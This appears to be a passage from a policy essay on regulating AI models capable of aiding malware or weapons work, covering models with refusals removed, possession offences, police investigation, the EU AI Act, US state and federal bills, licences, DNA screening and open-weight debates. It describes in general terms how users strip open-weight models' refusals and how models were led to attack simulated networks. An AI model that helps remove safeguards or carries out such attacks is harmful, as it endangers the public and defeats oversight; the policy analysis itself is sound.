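| Model | Did someone adapt it for malware? | Who else has a use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on malware and exploits | Yes | Penetration testers, makers of antivirus software |
| General model with its refusals removed | Partly; it now answers requests of every kind | Security researchers, police running simulations, people who dislike refusals |
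| General model published with few refusals | No | Anyone who wants a capable assistant |
| Model that lost refusals by accident during further training | No | The hospital or company that trained it |

The test works for abuse images because almost nobody has a lawful use for them. A model adapted to produce them is therefore adapted for crime, and a short list of defences covers the few people who need to examine it. Malware and exploits have many lawful users, so a criminal and a security firm could each have a model trained on them with identical weights.

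Removing a model's refusals is even weaker evidence of criminal purpose, because the change affects all subjects at once. A prosecutor would have to show that the person did it to create malware, and not to produce pornography or fiction or to avoid being lectured. The offence would also miss hackers who use some of the most capable models without adapting them. AISI's testers, for example, got Kimi K3.1 Pro to attack simulated networks without a jailbreak.

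Parliament could avoid these problems by banning any model that can write malware, but the ban would cover nearly every good programming model and apply to hospitals and schools as well as criminals.

Another approach would be to ban particular models by name. The UK Parliament considered something like this for fraud. The contents list of its *Crime and Policing Bill*, which became the 2026 Act, includes an offence of possessing a "specified article" under the heading "Other devices or software". A list might work for a few notorious models, but it would be hard to keep up to date because anyone can make another version under a new name.

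The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems tells member states to punish people who produce, sell or procure a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" a computer crime, if they also intend it to be used for one. It doesn't require states to punish possession. Germany's constitutional court considered dual-use programs in 2009, when a security professional, a lecturer and a computer user complained that the German version of the offence threatened their ordinary work. The court found that the offence covers only programs whose developers intended them for crime, not every program suitable for it. On that reading, a general model would be legal in Germany even if it were very good at hacking.

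Britain's hacking offence already covers people who obtain or adapt a model with criminal intent. It seems not to cover someone who downloads a model for an innocent reason and only later decides to misuse it. That gap is small, because the offence does cover any malware they then make with the model, as an article made for a computer crime. A new ban on possession would mainly extend the law to people with no provable criminal intent.

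### How the police find private users

Running a model locally hides the conversation, but a crime usually involves contact with other people. The police learned of Anderegg because he allegedly sent images to a child through Instagram. Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the images in October 2023 to the national clearing house for child abuse material. In the messages, the sender told the child that he had made the images with Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, got a warrant, and searched his home, laptop and phones.

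Purchases are another common source of evidence, particularly for weapons that need materials. In 2015 a British court sentenced Mohammed Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, to eight years in prison for trying to buy the poison ricin on the dark web. The seller, an undercover FBI agent, alerted the British police, who arrested Ali after he received a package of harmless powder. Ali said he had only been curious. A local model could have answered his questions privately, but he would still have had to buy the poison from someone.

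Undercover officers also take part in the forums where people look for partners, customers or approval. Relatives and colleagues report people who worry them, and an AI provider may report someone who has also used a hosted model. Hackers can work alone and buy very little, so the police often start with the attack and follow the payments, rented servers and reused account names. This method is less satisfactory because it starts after someone has already been harmed.

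In the United States, the police normally need a warrant to search a home computer, which requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The Constitution doesn't restrict a company's searches of its own servers in the same way. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) summarises an appeal by Adam Blocker, whose case began when Dropbox reported abuse images in his account. He argued that the company's cooperation with the clearing house made its search a government search, but the judges were sceptical. A report about files on a company's servers can therefore supply the grounds for a warrant, but nobody can make such a report about files that never leave a private disk.

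Once they have the machine, investigators may find a complete record of what the owner asked, or an encrypted disk. In Britain the police can serve a notice requiring a suspect to hand over the key, and refusing can bring up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse images. American courts disagree about whether forcing someone to reveal a password violates their right not to incriminate themselves.

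The 2026 Act will also let British border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse images. According to the factsheet, a scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for files that the police already know. In principle, the same method could find a popular stripped model, because every exact copy of a file has the same digital fingerprint. But the owner could change the fingerprint by compressing the model again or altering a single weight. A match also wouldn't show what the owner had used the model for.

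A careful person who works alone, needs no unusual materials and tells nobody about the plan may give the police nothing to notice. Such people existed before AI, but a capable local model could make them more dangerous if it replaces the accomplice or online forum they would otherwise have needed, since the police find suspects through both.

### Private questions and illegal models

People who think the state should have no power over private queries can build on *Stanley*. They can argue that asking a local model a question is close to reading a book or thinking aloud. A person might ask how a poison works because they are writing a novel, are afraid of a relative or have just watched a documentary. Someone who has only asked has hurt nobody, and the state could not consistently enforce a ban on asking without watching everyone's computer.

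A model can do much more than a book, however. It can adapt instructions to the equipment a person has, explain why an experiment failed and, with suitable software, attack a network on its own, as Kimi K3 did in a simulation. And if someone is preparing to spread a disease, the police can't wait until that person has done it.

That objection is convincing for attacks that a model carries out. When a local agent sends commands to somebody else's computer, its user is breaking into that computer, and a right to read in private is no defence. The objection is less convincing when the user only asks the model questions. The police need to act before an epidemic, but laws against attempts, and Britain's law on preparing terrorism, let them do so once there is evidence of intent, without making the question itself a crime.

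Punishing possession of stripped models is easiest to justify when police find a suspect early. Suppose officers search a laptop and find a model without refusals and a series of alarming questions about pathogens, but no materials and no clear plan. In the United States, they might have to return the laptop without bringing charges. A possession offence would allow a prosecution. It might also discourage casual users, who could no longer assume that downloading such a model was harmless.

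The offence would make too many other people guilty. Stripped models have had millions of downloads, and hardly any of their owners are likely to be planning an attack. The police couldn't investigate everyone who had one, so they would mostly discover the offence while investigating something else, and would then have wide discretion over whom to charge. An attacker could also avoid committing the offence by using a model that has few refusals in its original form, such as GLM-5.2.

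Governments already license dangerous things with lawful uses, such as guns and pathogens, and supporters could argue that they could also license stripped models for researchers. But licensing works reasonably well for objects that are hard to make and copy, whereas anyone with the original weights can make a stripped model in minutes and share copies while keeping their own.

An offence that requires criminal intent as well as possession of the model looks more reasonable. Britain has a similar offence for hacking, and it also punishes people who possess any article in circumstances that reasonably suggest a terrorist purpose. Congress could make it a crime to obtain or adapt a model in order to build a biological or chemical weapon, which would let prosecutors act before the suspect had taken a substantial step towards getting materials. The suspect's prompts would often be the best evidence,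 so someone who had deleted them might well avoid conviction.

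## What the law asks of developers, hosts and suppliers

People have downloaded stripped models millions of times, so a ban on possessing them would have to cover a huge number of private users. A rule for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models would cover only about five companies at present (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Companies also have revenue to lose and records that a regulator can inspect without searching anyone's home. Most proposals therefore target those who publish, host or supply, and leave private users to the criminal law.

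These rules work best while a company still controls what it makes. A developer can't put a filter back into a model that people have already downloaded, and a government can't easily punish a developer in another country.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act excuses publishers of open-weight models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

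The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act covers hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It gives filters on prompts and answers as one example of a safeguard, along with trained refusals, cleaned training data and staged access, but neither the code nor the Act requires every such model to have a filter. The safeguards developers choose must withstand attacks, including hostile retraining, and suit the way they release the model. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because monitoring is so difficult after publication, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on the model.

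Read strictly, the code sets a standard that trained refusals in an open-weight model can't meet, because people can easily remove them. A developer could still argue, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that the model isn't dangerous enough to need them.

The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but the computing threshold can miss capable models. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and each token used 32 billion of the model's trillion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took:

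6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a third of the threshold, although Kimi K2 was among the strongest open-weight models of 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Newer, larger models may well exceed the threshold.

The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users. It probably also doesn't cover most people who remove a model's refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that.

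### State laws in America

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Under both laws, harm counts as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In California, the incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

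Neither state requires a filter. A developer chooses its own safeguards, describes them and can be fined if it doesn't follow its plan. California's law counts publishing a model's weights as deploying it, so open-weight models are not exempt. The law doesn't exempt foreign developers either, but many use too little computing to be covered. Kimi K2's training used about 3% of the law's computing threshold.

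Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, objects that many policy proposals assume a single company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Open-source projects often have no such company. In California, open-source developers explained this problem to legislators and won changes that Slater thinks preserved openness without giving up on safety.

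### Washington's order and three bills

The Trump administration has mostly treated AI regulation as an obstacle in the race with China, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. An executive order of June 2, 2026 moved slightly toward oversight by setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

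The reviews now look less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as effectively approval before release, and reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The export-control order on Fable 5 had already shown that the government could force a hosted model offline.

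The June order doesn't require filters and can't compel a Chinese developer to do anything. American officials can still test a foreign model. CAISI and UK AISI both tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, but neither institute had the power to stop the release.

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

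- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced in July, it required large developers to register, publish a safety plan and undergo annual audits, according to PolicyRisk. It also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
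- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

Hashim and colleagues mention no explicit filter requirement in any of the three. But a regulator that can refuse approval could make a filter a condition of releasing a hosted model. For an open-weight model, it could ask before publication how dangerous the model is with its refusals removed.

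The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers AI in "interstate and foreign commerce". That gives Congress a basis for regulating a Chinese model offered to Americans, but an American regulator couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing a model in Beijing.

Testing also depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a pre-release test is effective only if CAISI can keep pace with every release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If open-weight models stay about five months behind closed ones at hacking, models as good at it as today's best public closed models could by then have been available to download for more than a year.

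None of these proposals is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

### Britain's proposed chatbot offence

On March 18, 2026, the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that for adult users, the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For children it covered much more, including pornography and encouragement of self-harm. Companies would have had to assess and address the risks before offering a chatbot in Britain, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison.

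The government opposed the offence and preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, the country's main law on internet services. The Lords' version doesn't appear to have survived. The wider bill became law on April 29, but in June the law firm RPC still described the chatbot offence as a proposal that posed no immediate risk to developers.

Prosecutors can investigate a developer under existing criminal law. RPC reports that Florida prosecutors sent criminal subpoenas to OpenAI over a gunman's use of ChatGPT before an attack at Florida State University. A prosecutor would find it harder to pursue the developer of an open-weight model, because the developer would hold no record of the conversation and somebody else might have removed the model's safeguards.

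| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it require filters? | Does it reach published weights? | Does it reach foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No, but developers must reduce serious risks | Yes | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Yes | On paper, if they are large enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | No | Yes | On paper, if they are large enough |
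| US order of June 2 | In force | No | Only through a review before publication | Only if they cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No binding safety standards | Emergency powers could help only before publication | Possibly, but hard to enforce |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Could be a condition of approval | Probably, before publication | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Could be part of the safety standards | Probably, before publication | Unclear |
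| UK chatbot offence | Apparently dropped | No, but a developer without safeguards risked prosecution | Possibly, through the ban on developing or supplying | Yes, if they supplied Britain, but hard to enforce |

### What the licences forbid

Developers can also set rules for a model's users through its licence. The terms of the best-known open-weight models differ widely:

| Model | Weapons and malware | Removing safeguards |
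|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | Forbidden by name | Forbidden |
| Google's Gemma 3 | Dangerous, illegal and malicious uses forbidden | Forbids attempts to get around safety filters |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Users must obey the law | No specific ban |
| DeepSeek's R1 | No restriction | No restriction |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | No restriction | No restriction |

The Kimi K2 licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that newer Chinese licences require some large business users to negotiate a separate agreement. These terms protect the developer's income but do nothing to prevent misuse.

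No developer appears to have enforced a weapons or malware clause against a private user. To do so, a developer would have to learn what the person had done on their own computer, then sue under contract or copyright law. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, and someone who got a stripped copy from a stranger may never have agreed to the licence.

A developer could more easily ask a hosting site to take down altered copies of its model than stop people using them on their own machines. But thousands of models with their safeguards removed remain on Hugging Face. A licence can also do little by itself. In its terms for Gemma 3, Google reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no connection to a copy that runs offline.

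### Duties on repositories and cloud companies

No Western government appears to require model repositories such as Hugging Face to check whether a model still refuses requests for weapons. Britain's ban on supplying models adapted to make child abuse images, which has not yet taken effect, is one precedent for regulating distributors. Another is a California law on labelling AI-generated content. As passed in 2025, it forbids hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required labels, starting in January 2027.

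A similar rule for refusals would be affordable. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025. If testing each one took ten minutes on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, testing them all would take about 33,000 hours and cost about $67,000. The actual cost would be higher because the largest models need many chips at once, but a large repository could probably still afford it.

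Deciding what to do with the results would be harder. The test would flag Z.AI's original GLM-5.2 as well as models that somebody had stripped of safeguards, and it would also flag models that security researchers need. A repository could require users to identify themselves before downloading flagged models. That would deter some casual users, but others would get the same files from a foreign site or from each other.

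In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs. It doesn't appear to have made the rule final. The reporting duty wouldn't have covered an American who rented a server to run a trained model.

### Bills and plans against Chinese models

A bill proposed by Senator Josh Hawley in January 2025 came closest to banning private use. The law firm Steptoe (2026) summarises it as a ban on importing AI technology developed or produced in China. The bill made no exception for downloads or personal use, so downloading DeepSeek's R1 at home might have become illegal. Its penalties were those of export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation.

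A year later the bill had not moved past introduction, and it will lapse when this Congress ends. Even if it had passed, a court might have struck it down. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned a law that made Americans ask the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, because it burdened their right to receive information.

Later proposals have focused on businesses and government agencies. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials weighing security warnings, limits on government purchases and use of the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer for copying American models. Listing one would do little about local use, since people still download models from Z.AI, which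 has been on the list since January 2025.

In September, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two months later, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions. It wasn't clear that the idea had much support.

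On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a joint investigation. They found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, often under other names and inside other products. Their recommendations fall under five headings, including "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running", and none of the headings mentions a ban on private use.

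A ban on business use would be a poor way to prevent attacks. Would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July. (Anthropic publishes no open-weight models.) The committees' other concerns, such as hidden flaws and dependence on China, are better reasons to restrict what a bank or a government agency runs.

### Screening DNA orders

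Rules on materials apply to an attacker regardless of which AI model they used. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

No U.S. federal law appears to require every supplier to screen. In 2024 the White House published a screening framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would require all suppliers to screen, but it doesn't appear to have passed.

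US law requires laboratories to register before they possess certain dangerous pathogens or some synthetic genetic material that could produce them. British screening guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a wider biotechnology law, which still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

Most large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders voluntarily. Members of their main industry group say they represent about 80% of the world's capacity, but a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that is outside the group or screens badly. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. The fragments were harmless as delivered, and the FBI knew about the test.

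Local use is a problem for DNA screening too, because some laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA without an outside order. The manufacturer can build screening into the machine and check who buys it. This is easier to enforce than a filter on a private computer, because few companies make these machines and nobody can download one.

### Patching software

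Malware has no ingredients to restrict, so the nearest equivalent in computer security is to fix the software that attackers target. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From December 2027 they must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a US draft law from the summer, included support for people who maintain critical open-source software, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. This is a sensible use of public money because volunteers maintain many programs that large companies depend on, and AI models can now find flaws faster than a volunteer can fix them.

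A few dozen suppliers can screen most DNA orders, but a software patch protects only those who install it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a while. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox's published fixes into exploits. Legal duties on software makers will therefore help most where updates install automatically, and least with old hospital equipment that no longer receives them.

### The argument over open weights

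The main arguments for restricting open weights are that a release cannot be undone and that users can remove the safeguards. Even supporters of open weights accept much of this case. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia and more than 250 other organisations also signed, says that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

The letter opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. It adds that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly. Much of what we know about how refusals fail, and about filtering training data to prevent misuse, comes from experiments that require access to the weights.

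Privacy and independence are further reasons to keep open weights legal. A user in another country doesn't have to trust an American company or the US government, and a customer who runs Kimi K3 on their own servers can't lose it to an order like the one on Fable 5.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But he disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop, produce and distribute. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

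The biological argument is more convincing than a general claim about attackers and defenders. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can make people immune to a disease that fast. The letter's argument about defence is therefore stronger for hacking, although it assumes that defenders can install fixes in time.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) suspects that Anthropic's position would hold back open models without an outright ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Masnick considers distillation a form of learning rather than theft, and warns that restrictions would leave the world building on Chinese models.

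Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models only they control, while Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. OpenAI still signed the letter a few days after it appeared, as did Google. The makers of LM Studio and Ollama, two programs for running open-weight models, also signed.

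Several proposals fall between a ban and no rules. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model in stages as they show that each stage is safe. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, provided they regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

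### Does another release add any risk?

Opponents of restrictions often ask about marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from a release compared with what people can already get:

marginal risk = risk after the release − risk without it

On this view, a restriction achieves nothing if an attacker can use another model instead. The Next Web points out that Anthropic made much the same argument against the order on Fable 5 in June, and that about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter demanding that the order be reversed. The comparison is limited because Anthropic could correct a mistake with Fable 5, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do with its own.

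For hacking, the marginal-risk argument is a strong one against restricting only American developers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and attackers could still use them even if every American company stopped publishing weights.

The developer of the most capable open-weight model can't rely on the argument. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on some simulated networks, so its release probably added some risk even though closed models already performed as well.

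The House committees cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The reports are evidence that criminals use such models, but they don't show that the attacker needed this one or ran it privately.

In biology, the studies of beginners gave mixed results and used models from 2025. Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares the best open-weight models of late 2026 with earlier ones, so a developer can't point to good evidence that a new release gives beginners no more help than earlier models did.

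The changing baseline that Petropoulos and colleagues criticised in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is a problem here too. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the one before, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰). A fixed limit avoids this. California's law comes close to setting one, because it disregards public information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers just by showing that a competitor's model gives them too.

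A fixed limit on a model's biological ability, tested before release with its refusals removed, would not affect most open-weight models and would prevent an irreversible mistake. But it would have to bind Chinese developers too. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

There are small signs that Chinese developers will limit or delay what they release. Moonshot removed some hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. In August Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed Z.AI was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. Z.AI has since published the weights.
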